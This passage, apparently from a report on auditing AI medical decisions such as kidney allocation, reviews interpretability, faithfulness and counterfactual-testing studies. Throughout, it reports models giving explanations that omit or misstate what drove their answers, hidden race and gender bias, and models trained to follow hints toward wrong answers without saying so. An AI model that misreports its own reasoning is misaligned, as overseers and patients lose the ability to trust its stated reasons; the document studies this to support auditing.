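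Setting a direction to zero can be a drastic edit, since neither group of files started at zero. Affine editing is a gentler method that moves every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. In the example, the groups average 7 and 2 along u, so the midpoint is 4.5. Both versions of A end up at (7.5, 0), which is closer to where they started than zeroing would leave them.

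### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

This approach has succeeded most clearly with protected attributes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. They used real résumés and changed the name and pronouns to signal that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a short reminder that discrimination is illegal or a long statement of fairness principles.

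The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, where the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these commercial models for their reasoning removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, and they persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

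Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, on 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns had flipped its decision. Its reasoning never acknowledged either attribute. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that skills from a government and military career would transfer. It rejected Todd Baker, whose résumé was otherwise identical, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

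Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models they had tested. They found race and gender directions using a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, and applied affine editing to every word at every layer. The gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The edit worked even when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group. Deleting names from a file would leave such clues in place. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) similarly warns that medical models trained on clinical notes with race removed may still carry bias into their decisions.

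As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two models and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting also rose from 53.5% to 67%. That increase is larger than any of the average gaps between groups, so the edit probably made the model more lenient towards everyone as well as more even-handed.

### Searching without a list of suspects

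Karvonen and Marks had to choose race and gender in advance, because the two groups of files define the direction. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction in the dictionary, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any given word. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

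Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used this method on two small Gemma 2 models from Google, with hospital discharge summaries as input. They looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best predictor responded to the words "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. A test that varied only the patient's stated race would not have uncovered these associations.

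Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affected decisions by artificially turning it up and asking the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature linked to White patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger one. The models' outputs included the patient's race before the answer, as the prompt required, but race never appeared as a factor in their reasoning. These effects were measured with the feature at high strength, so they don't show how much it influences decisions about ordinary patients.

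Switching off the feature gave mixed results. When the smaller model invented case histories of patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Switching off the feature cut this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it only to 64%. Ahsan and Wallace then tried more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from clinical notes. In these tasks, stating that a patient was Black rather than White shifted the models' answers. Switching off all the race features they had found barely changed this shift, but an instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced it in four of the five tests.

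If ablating a drinking feature left a kidney recommendation unchanged, this would be weak evidence that the model ignores drinking, because drinking might still influence the recommendation through features the tester didn't find. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race, for example, may be spread across many clinical concepts in realistic notes.

### Can one feature detect alcohol abuse?

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) measured how well single features match medical facts. The 65,536 features came from an autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Shen compared them with 1,000 clinical trials in which experts had marked 167 attributes of the entry requirements, such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the feature that matched best on half of the trials and tested it on the other half.

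For 58 of the 167 attributes, the best single feature detected the attribute with an F1 score above 0.5. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Random directions reached that score for 19 attributes and the model's individual neurons for only 5, so the autoencoder clearly helps. But about two-thirds of the attributes had no single feature that met this modest standard, and the totals don't show whether alcohol abuse was among the 58. Even a good detector would show only that Llama represents alcohol abuse, because the test involved no choice between patients.

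Feature names can also mislead. Shen had a language model name 11,082 features and checked whether a second model, given only the name, could pick out the passages that activated the feature. Only 1,772 names, or 16%, passed. Ahsan and Wallace found that names based on general text could be badly wrong in medicine. In hospital notes, a feature labelled as relating to highway development responded to dialysis and blood flow. Someone searching for a "drinking" feature should therefore test it on transplant files before relying on it. Shen's results come from a single autoencoder, so they don't show whether another one would isolate the same attributes.

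### Blame inside models

No published study appears to have looked inside a model to see whether it uses drinking history, dependents or social worth when it chooses between patients. The closest work concerns blame in general. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models stories in which someone is harmed and asked how responsible or blameworthy each person was. In one story, a general, a platoon leader and a soldier all play a part in a strike that injures workers.

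Yu and colleagues trained probes on five small open models to detect five considerations that psychologists link to blame: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. The probes detected intention and duty best, with accuracy approaching 90% in three of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then pushed the activations along each probe's direction to see whether the models' judgments changed as psychological theory predicts. They compared the results with pushes in a random direction and in the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Intention and duty passed this test in all five models. The ability to prevent the harm passed least often, and only at isolated layers.

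That last result bears on the objection that drinkers have little control over their addiction. If models' judgments of blame depend only weakly on control, the models might assign as much blame to a patient whose drinking began as an illness as to one who chose to drink. This is a guess, because the stories don't involve patients or scarce treatment, and the models tested have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

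Other studies of model internals are less directly relevant. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that correspond to broad moral concepts, and *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) separates reasoning about rules from reasoning about outcomes. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares a probe's reading of a person's motives with the rating the model gives at the same moment. This design would suit a search for concealment in kidney recommendations, where a study could compare an internal signal of blame with the model's stated reasons.

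### When drinking and prognosis overlap

A more basic objection is that a concept may not have its own direction. Heavy drinking damages the liver, so a model may represent a drinking history and a poor prognosis in overlapping ways. In the two-number example, suppose the first number also carries the model's estimate of A's prognosis. Ablating the drinking direction cuts that number from 9 to 4.8. If the recommendation then changes, the tester can't tell whether the model was counting the drinking itself or has just lost medical information.

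The tester could instead remove only the part of the drinking direction that doesn't overlap with prognosis, by setting the second number to zero. Candidate A then becomes (9, 0) as a former drinker and (6, 0) as a non-drinker. The prognosis is intact, but the two versions still differ, so the model could still be responding to the drinking. Yu and colleagues used a similar subtraction to reduce the overlap between their five directions. Although such a subtraction can narrow down what an edit changes, it can't separate two facts that the model has merged.

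Edits can also push a model into states it would never reach by reading a file. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical models, gives this warning about its own ablations. In an extreme case, the Gemma 3 models stopped giving valid answers after Karvonen and Marks set the models' race and gender directions to zero. A tester who ablates the model's representation of drinking should therefore check that the model still answers ordinary medical questions correctly, and that removing a random direction doesn't change its recommendations as much.

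### Models that outsiders cannot open

All the interventions described here require access to a model's activations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give customers that access to their main commercial models, so Karvonen and Marks could measure the bias of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but not edit it out. Inspecting an open model instead doesn't solve the problem, because two models can reach the same recommendation in different ways. Shen's system passes information from Llama's features to closed models, which makes their predictions about clinical trials more accurate, but the features describe only how Llama processes a trial's documents.

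A hospital that operates an open model can run these tests itself, and a developer can run them on its own models. A hospital that buys access to a closed model can see only the files it sends and the answers it gets back, so it needs the developer to run the tests or give an auditor access to the model.

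## The third view: ask the model what it used

A hospital that can't inspect a commercial model can still ask it questions. After the model recommends Candidate B, a doctor can type "Did A's drinking affect your choice?" and get an answer in seconds. Measuring how the drinking affected A's chances, by contrast, takes many runs of the same file.

The model's answer is also specific to A, while a behavioural audit mostly yields averages. A model's stated reasons are usually the only evidence that doctors and patients see, so even someone who distrusts those reasons needs to know how misleading they are. The answer may occasionally include a factor that no tester had thought to vary.

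Some evidence suggests that these reasons are informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictor models guessed how other models would behave, with and without reading those models' explanations. Reading the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even for the models with the most helpful explanations, this corrected only roughly a third of the wrong guesses.

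### Four ways to ask

A self-report check compares what a model says influenced it with what tests show influenced it. Testers can collect the model's side of that comparison in four ways:

| What the tester collects | Example | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The reasoning the model writes before it recommends B | Whether the recommendation changes when an editor changes the drinking history |
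| Reasons given afterwards | "Why did you choose B?" | The same edit, or an edit that supplies something the model said was missing |
| Numerical weights | "From −100 to 100, how heavily did you weigh past drinking?" | Weights estimated from many of the model's choices |
| A prediction | "Whom would you have recommended if A had never drunk?" | The model's answer to the edited file in a new conversation |

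A chain of thought can shape the recommendation because the model writes it first. Reasons the model gives afterwards can't, and may only be a plausible defence of its choice. Numerical weights describe a general policy, so they can be accurate on average but wrong about Candidate A.

Predictions are the easiest answers to check, because running the model on the edited file shows whether the prediction was right. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers. They found that each model did this better than other models could. But a model could predict correctly by working out its answer to the imagined case, without any knowledge of why it gave the original one. A tester who can ask the hypothetical question can usually run the edited file instead.

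Doing well on one check doesn't guarantee doing well on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical models, distinguishes explaining a current answer from identifying a realistic change that would justify a different one, and warns against combining them in one score. Chance also complicates every check because a model's answers and explanations can both vary between identical runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so one run can't settle whether an explanation is accurate.

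### Measuring the match between reasons and effects

The most developed comparison of reasons with effects comes from Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*. They calculate two numbers for every concept in a question, such as a patient's age. The causal effect measures how much the model's answers shift when an editor changes that concept and nothing else:

CE = average over alternative values c′ of Σ P(y | c′) × ln[ P(y | c′) / P(y | c) ]

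Here c is the original value of the concept, and the sum is over the possible answers y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged, and it grows as the edit changes them more.

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and edited versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the question's concepts. It approaches 1 when the explanations cite influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

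Suppose that the model recommends Candidate A in 40% of runs with the original file, and that an editor tries one alternative value for each of four facts. All the figures are invented:

| Fact about A | Edited value | Model recommends A after the edit | Causal effect | Explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking history | Never drunk | 65% | 0.127 | 10% |
| Dependents | No children | 35% | 0.005 | 30% |
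| Age | 60 instead of 45 | 20% | 0.092 | 60% |
| Tissue match | Poorer match | 15% | 0.149 | 90% |

For the drinking history, the calculation is:

0.65 × ln(0.65 / 0.40) + 0.35 × ln(0.35 / 0.60) ≈ 0.127

The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.40. It is low mainly because drinking history has the second-largest effect but the fewest mentions. If the explanations mentioned drinking history 80% of the time, the correlation would rise to 0.99.

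A model can still score highly while rarely mentioning the facts it used. If it cited each fact a tenth as often as in that improved case (8%, 3%, 6% and 9%), the correlation would stay at 0.99, but more than nine in ten explanations would leave out the drinking. The causal effect also ignores direction, so if a model described A's children as a point in A's favour while counting them against A, the measure would show only that the children mattered and that the model mentioned them. Anyone using the score to look for covert reliance should therefore publish the two columns as well as the correlation.

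### Results for models from 2024 and earlier

Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-4o also wrote the edits for all three models.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
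|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The scores are too uncertain to rank the models. For example, GPT-4o's score on the social-bias questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the question was ambiguous. But when mentions of wealth were removed from the question, both frequently picked the man who had asked for help with measurements, although the question was just as ambiguous. Wealth had by far the largest causal effect on GPT-4o's answers, but the model's explanations never cited it. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught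 the models to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

A kidney model could similarly decline to choose between A and B because A's file mentions heavy drinking, but cite a lack of medical information as the reason. A tester should count refusal as a possible answer, since an audit that recorded only which patient the model picked would miss such cases.

In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state, and almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects. These are ordinary clinical facts that there is no obvious reason for a model to hide, so explanations can omit an influence even when the subject isn't sensitive.

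### Newer measurements

Later studies also find that models' stated reasons only partly match what actually influenced them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) had models choose between options described by several attributes and name the attribute that decided each choice. In a version with six attributes, the models' past choices predicted their new ones well, but the models often named an attribute other than the one that had driven the choice.

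*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether medical models' answers depended on the clinical concepts they cited by removing those concepts. The answers depended on only 19.2% of the cited symptoms and 31.8% of the cited anatomical findings. These figures may understate the accuracy of the models' explanations, because a model could use two symptoms that point to the same disease and give the same answer after losing either one. Even so, a doctor reading such an explanation would have little basis for guessing which cited facts had mattered.

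Some of the mismatches Baig and colleagues found in their hotel study were also large. Brand accounted for 2% of the total influence on the models' choices but appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons.

### Supplying what the model said was missing

When a model rejects a candidate, it often names something the file lacks. It might write that it chose B because A's file contains no evidence of sobriety. A tester can then add that evidence and ask again.

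Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on six small open models. The questions were factual, such as which film's director died later, and each option came with a short profile. If a model said it ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence that did. As controls, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and both sentences to the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned.

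In one of three experiments, adding the missing fact switched the model to the rejected option significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two sentences caused the switch there, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The other two experiments showed no significant difference. In the strongest result, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to the unmentioned one, so this effect did not depend on the content of the reason. An editor who adds proof of sobriety to A's file should therefore also try adding something irrelevant, such as a line about parking at the clinic.

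In about 32% of the specific complaints, the model said a fact was missing when the profile contained it. When Rastogi asked for a reason, the share of cases in which models named a defect in a rejected option rose from 21% to 73%, but accuracy stayed at 68%. The models in this study have at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may make fewer false complaints.

### Can a model state its own weights?

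Researchers can ask a model for numbers instead of reasons. In an early study, *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between pairs of invented immigrants 10,000 times, and separately interviewed the models about which attributes mattered. Some answers fitted the choices well. For example, GPT-4 objected strongly to past unauthorised entry in its interview, and it almost always rejected applicants with that history. But Mao and Zhao compared the interviews with the choices by reading them, and a model trained on a lot of text about immigration could give sensible answers without any knowledge of its own decisions.

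Plunkett and colleagues designed an experiment to exclude that possibility. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never stated the weights, and the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense.

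To find out which weights the models had actually learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and fitted this formula:

P(choose option a over option b) = σ(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w₅(a₅ − b₅))

Each w is the weight on one attribute, a₁ and b₁ are the two options' values for the first attribute, and σ again converts the total to a probability. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't work out the weights from those choices.

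| Correlation between stated weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the random weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the random weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After extra training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the extra training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. The original models scored near zero, which confirms that the later accuracy didn't come from guessing what people usually like. The gain is large, but at a correlation of 0.74, GPT-4o's stated weights account for only about 55% of the variation in the weights it used. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation on record for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

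Any weight a model puts on drinking or dependents would come from ordinary training, so it matters whether models can also report weights they absorbed that way. Plunkett and colleagues tested this by asking the models to choose on behalf of 100 new characters for whom they hadn't instilled preferences. The correlation between the weights GPT-4o reported and those estimated from its choices was 0.46, and it rose to 0.71 after training on accurate reports. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

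This is encouraging, but common sense could explain part of it. If a model chooses cereal for Jean Valjean according to popular ideas about the character, it can state those same ideas when asked for its weights. The method would then fail in the cases that matter most to an auditor, where the model's choices differ from what people would expect it to say. For example, training text is full of arguments that doctors shouldn't punish drinkers, and a model could repeat them when asked for its weight on drinking while still choosing the non-drinker more often. For the instilled weights, the model had no such arguments to repeat, because people don't write about how much Macbeth should care about ceilings.

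Plunkett and colleagues also leave open how the models produce accurate reports. The training that taught a preference may also have taught the matching description, without the model examining anything inside itself. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that stating the weight on one factor is much easier than describing a whole computation. In the kidney case, a model might correctly report that it gives drinking some weight but fail to report that it ignores drinking by patients who have children.

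### Biased reasoning and biased answers

A reviewer might try to catch a biased recommendation by looking for bias in the model's chain of thought. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly biased reasoning correlates with biased answers in five small open models. Their questions came from a benchmark covering 11 kinds of bias, including age, nationality and social class. They used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether each piece of reasoning was biased.

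Biased reasoning and biased answers were positively correlated for most kinds of bias, but the correlation was always below 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would therefore miss many biased answers and flag many unbiased ones.

The true link may be stronger than the reported correlations. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including any that went against the stereotype or came from misreading, and Llama's judgments of the reasoning would have contained errors too. Both kinds of error lower a correlation. The researchers also contrast the models with people, whose biased decisions they assume come from biased thoughts. But they tested no people, and the minister on the Seattle committee said its members had been unaware of some of their biases.

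In another of the study's experiments, Rajwal and colleagues found that the models' answers became less biased when unbiased reasoning was inserted into the prompt, and more biased when the inserted reasoning was biased. The chain of thought is still worth reading because it can evidently affect the answer, even though it is an unreliable record of the other influences.

### Training models to report their influences

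Several teams have tried to train models to report more accurately what influenced their answers. Most start with a hint whose influence is easy to measure, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, an accurate account of its reasoning should include the hint.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used verbalization fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. They found cases where a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. They had Claude rewrite that reasoning to acknowledge the hint, then trained Llama on the rewritten versions. The share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint rose from 8% to 43% for kinds of hint that the training hadn't included.

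They then trained the model further, rewarding it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them almost every time, but it acknowledged them in 94% of those answers, so only 6% of all its answers followed an unacknowledged hint. Without verbalization fine-tuning, the figure was 88%. A third version had first learned to ignore hints, which worked well until the further training, after which 99% of its answers followed an unacknowledged hint.

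In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on a stricter test. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint, and the training favours reasoning that makes this prediction correct. The reasoning therefore has to show whether the hint changed the answer. On one set of logic questions, before training, the second model detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had influenced gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. After gpt-oss-120b was trained, the second model detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. In one example, the trained model reasoned that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the answer the user had suggested.

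Training also worked much better than instructions. When Hase and Potts told a large Qwen model exactly how the test worked, its reasoning improved somewhat, but its combined score for catching influences and avoiding false alarms was 25 points higher after training than with the best prompt.

Two of their other results are less promising for kidney recommendations. When they replaced the hints with ordinary variations on a question, such as asking about the least instead of the most, predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training also raised the combined score only from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one. A drinking history is usually a reason against a patient. The comparison is loose, because the hints against an answer were blunt notes such as a label marking it incorrect. Still, it would be risky to assume that a model trained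 on favourable hints will disclose that it marked A down for drinking.

Models can also learn to notice an influence without learning to disclose it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) first trained two models with 8 billion parameters to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word or hint had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 between their answers and the truth. But when asked for an explanation, the same models often wrote that the added word had no effect. A kidney model with this training might answer correctly when a doctor asks whether A's drinking affected its decision, yet still deny in the written recommendation that the drinking had any influence.

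Cheah and colleagues then rewarded explanations that mentioned an influential addition or left out an unimportant one. When the additions were hints about what someone else believed, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. But training on one kind of addition barely helped with another. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.18 on these hints, and Qwen showed no comparable gain.

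OpenAI has taken a different approach, which it calls confessions. It trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. The report was rewarded only for honesty, so that admitting a violation wouldn't lower the model's reward. The method is meant to reveal broken rules. If the hospital had told the model to ignore drinking, an honest confession should reveal any use of it. Without that instruction, the model could rely on the drinking and have no violation to report.

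### Citing an attribute without using it

A model rewarded for mentioning influences might learn to mention everything. A kidney model could then write in every recommendation that it had considered the patient's drinking. It would never omit that influence, but a reviewer could no longer tell from its reasons when drinking had mattered.

Even without special training, models cite facts they didn't use. In one case from *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a model listed the mother's substance use among its grounds for a diagnosis, although that fact had no effect on its answer. A reader could easily have concluded that the model was judging the mother.

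To test for this, a researcher must find cases where changing the attribute doesn't change the answer, and count how often the model cites it anyway. Turpin and colleagues ran such a test. Before their trained model was rewarded for following hints, it correctly avoided attributing its answers to an irrelevant hint of an unfamiliar kind 97% of the time. As the rewards changed its behaviour, it moved towards acknowledging the hint almost every time. This was mostly accurate, because nearly every answer did follow the hint by then, but the same habit would mislead people where the hint affected fewer answers. The model also sometimes used similar language when the question contained no hint.

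The other two methods penalise false citations directly, and the penalty seems to work. Hase and Potts kept false alarms below 3% in the logic test. Cheah and colleagues used equal numbers of influential and unimportant additions, so a model that mentioned all of them would have scored zero. They also checked whether their models were copying out large parts of the question to include the right word, and found no sign of it.

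Even a low rate of false alarms can matter when real influence is rare. Suppose that drinking affects the recommendation in 100 of 1,000 kidney cases, and that a model cites drinking in 87% of those cases and in 3% of the other 900. It would cite drinking correctly 87 times and wrongly 27 times, so nearly a quarter of the patients told that drinking affected their recommendation would be misinformed.

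A model can also make its explanations accurate by changing its decisions. If it tends to write that drinking mattered, it could pass an accuracy test by giving drinking more weight. Hase and Potts found little sign of this in their tests with hints; predictions based on the model's answers alone barely improved. Cheah and colleagues can't rule it out, because they measured influence only once, before training, and acknowledge that their models' decisions may later have shifted to fit those measurements. A developer who trains a kidney model to disclose its use of drinking should measure the effect of drinking on its recommendations again after training, to check that only the model's explanations changed.

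## When does a changed recommendation show reliance?

Checks on a model's internals and explanations depend on behavioural tests to establish what influenced a recommendation. If those tests count instability as reliance, the error carries over to the other checks. Suppose an editor changes Candidate A's file from "drank heavily for ten years" to "has never drunk alcohol", and the recommendation switches to A. The model may have been counting the drinking against A, or it may be so sensitive to wording that almost any change to that line would have switched the recommendation.

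*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that a counterfactual pair alone can't separate these explanations, because changing an attribute in a text also changes the words. Every edit is what epidemiologists call a compound treatment, like a pill whose coating might have its own effects.

One study's main example uses 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Swapping the gendered words changed a small DeepSeek model's answers 14.9% of the time. Rewording one sentence while keeping its meaning changed them 14.1% of the time, a gap that could easily be chance. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that gender sways one diagnosis in seven. In a larger model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant, so the larger model was somewhat sensitive to gender itself, though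 far less than one would infer from the 7.4% alone.

### A baseline of harmless rewording

Yang and colleagues propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much text, because larger changes affect models' answers more. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, a model's answer flipped in 6% of cases when a paraphrase changed 5% of the text, and in 14% when it changed 60%.

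To build the baseline, a program measures what share of the text the edit changed. A language model then paraphrases the original, trying up to 50 times to change the same share to within half a percentage point. In one file, swapping the patient's gender changed a single word fragment, so the matching paraphrase described an ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense". Changing "drank heavily for ten years" to "has never drunk alcohol" would need a slightly larger paraphrase, such as "was a heavy drinker for a decade".

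Yang and colleagues used this baseline to recheck an earlier study, which had reported that patients' gender and writing style affected models' medical advice. They tested four kinds of edit on three questions about 100 patients, with two Llama models and five measures of change. Only 5 of the 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than paraphrasing. All five involved adding emphatic language, such as exclamations, to the smaller model's prompts, and none involved gender.

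Large effects are still detectable against the paraphrasing baseline. When the researchers swapped a patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models' answers flipped 87% and 96% of the time, far more than after paraphrasing. But a test with 100 patients could miss an effect of a few percentage points. A paraphrase may also change the medical meaning slightly, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to mean that an edit's effect can't be distinguished from the effect of rewording, not that the attribute has no effect.

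Running the same file many times helps account for randomness in a model's answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a permutation test. The tester pools the answers to both versions, repeatedly shuffles them into two groups and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original ones. If the model picks Candidate A in 40 of 100 runs with the drinking history and 65 of 100 without it, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would produce a gap that large.

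An effect larger than the model's own randomness shows that the edit mattered, but the cause could still be the wording rather than the attribute. In Yang and colleagues' recheck, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the model's own randomness, but only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the paraphrase baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two.

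### Why measures of change disagree

A tester can count how many decisions flip, measure how far the probabilities move, or measure how far they move in a particular direction. These can give different answers about the same edit. Here are invented probabilities that a model recommends each of four patients who have never drunk, followed by the probabilities after each of two edits:

| Patient | Original file | After adding a drinking history | After rewording only |
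|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 45% | 35% | 55% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Decisions that cross 50%** | | 0 | 1 |
| **Average size of change** | | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Average change with its sign** | | −10 points | 0 |

Rewording appears more influential than drinking history when we count flipped recommendations, and equally influential when we measure the size of the changes. Only the signed average shows that the drinking history lowers every patient's chances.

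To measure size, Yang and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with their midpoint M, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The result runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. It registers a fall from 95% to 85% that a count of flips would miss. For direction, they fit a regression:

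change = β × d + error

Here d is +1 for an edit in one direction and −1 for the reverse, and β is the average shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's.

The regression found a bias in a task where the researchers expected one. They gave two Qwen models thousands of biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, making a biography female instead of male lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to cut a 50% probability to 38%. Yet swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model was nearly certain about most biographies. A transplant team that counted flips might call such a model unbiased, even though the bias could decide the team's closest cases.

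Yang and colleagues retested 70 scenarios about decisions such as loans and found that none of 14 changes to a person's race, gender or age exceeded the paraphrase baseline. But the retest compared only how much the answers changed, not in which direction, so this null result doesn't rule out a consistent preference. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to increase a 50% chance to 73%. Paraphrases that moved the answers just as far, but in random directions, would have had an average effect near zero.

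### Adding a baseline to the 1,000 pairs

The invented test of 1,000 kidney cases found 120 discordant pairs. Suppose that the tester also rewords the drinking history in each case without changing the facts, and gets 110 flips, split evenly:

| Change to the patient's file | Patients who gain the kidney | Patients who lose it | Total flips | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former heavy drinker becomes lifelong non-drinker | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
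| Drinking history reworded | 55 | 55 | 110 | 0 |

The flip rates, 12% and 11%, are too close to tell apart, but the balance between flips in each direction differs. McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips each way, gives a statistic of 13.3 for the drinking edit and 0 for the rewording.

A preference for non-drinkers produces some flips and prevents others, so subtracting one total from the other understates the effect of drinking. Compared with rewording, the drinking edit led 25 more patients to gain the kidney and 15 fewer to lose it, yet the totals differ by only 10. The estimated effect of drinking is still 4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval widens from about 2–6 points to roughly 1–7 because the baseline is also an estimate.

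Suppose instead that 75 patients had gained the kidney after rewording and 35 had lost it. The net gain would be 40, the same as for the drinking edit. The tester would have no evidence that drinking mattered, since rewording alone would have helped patients as much.

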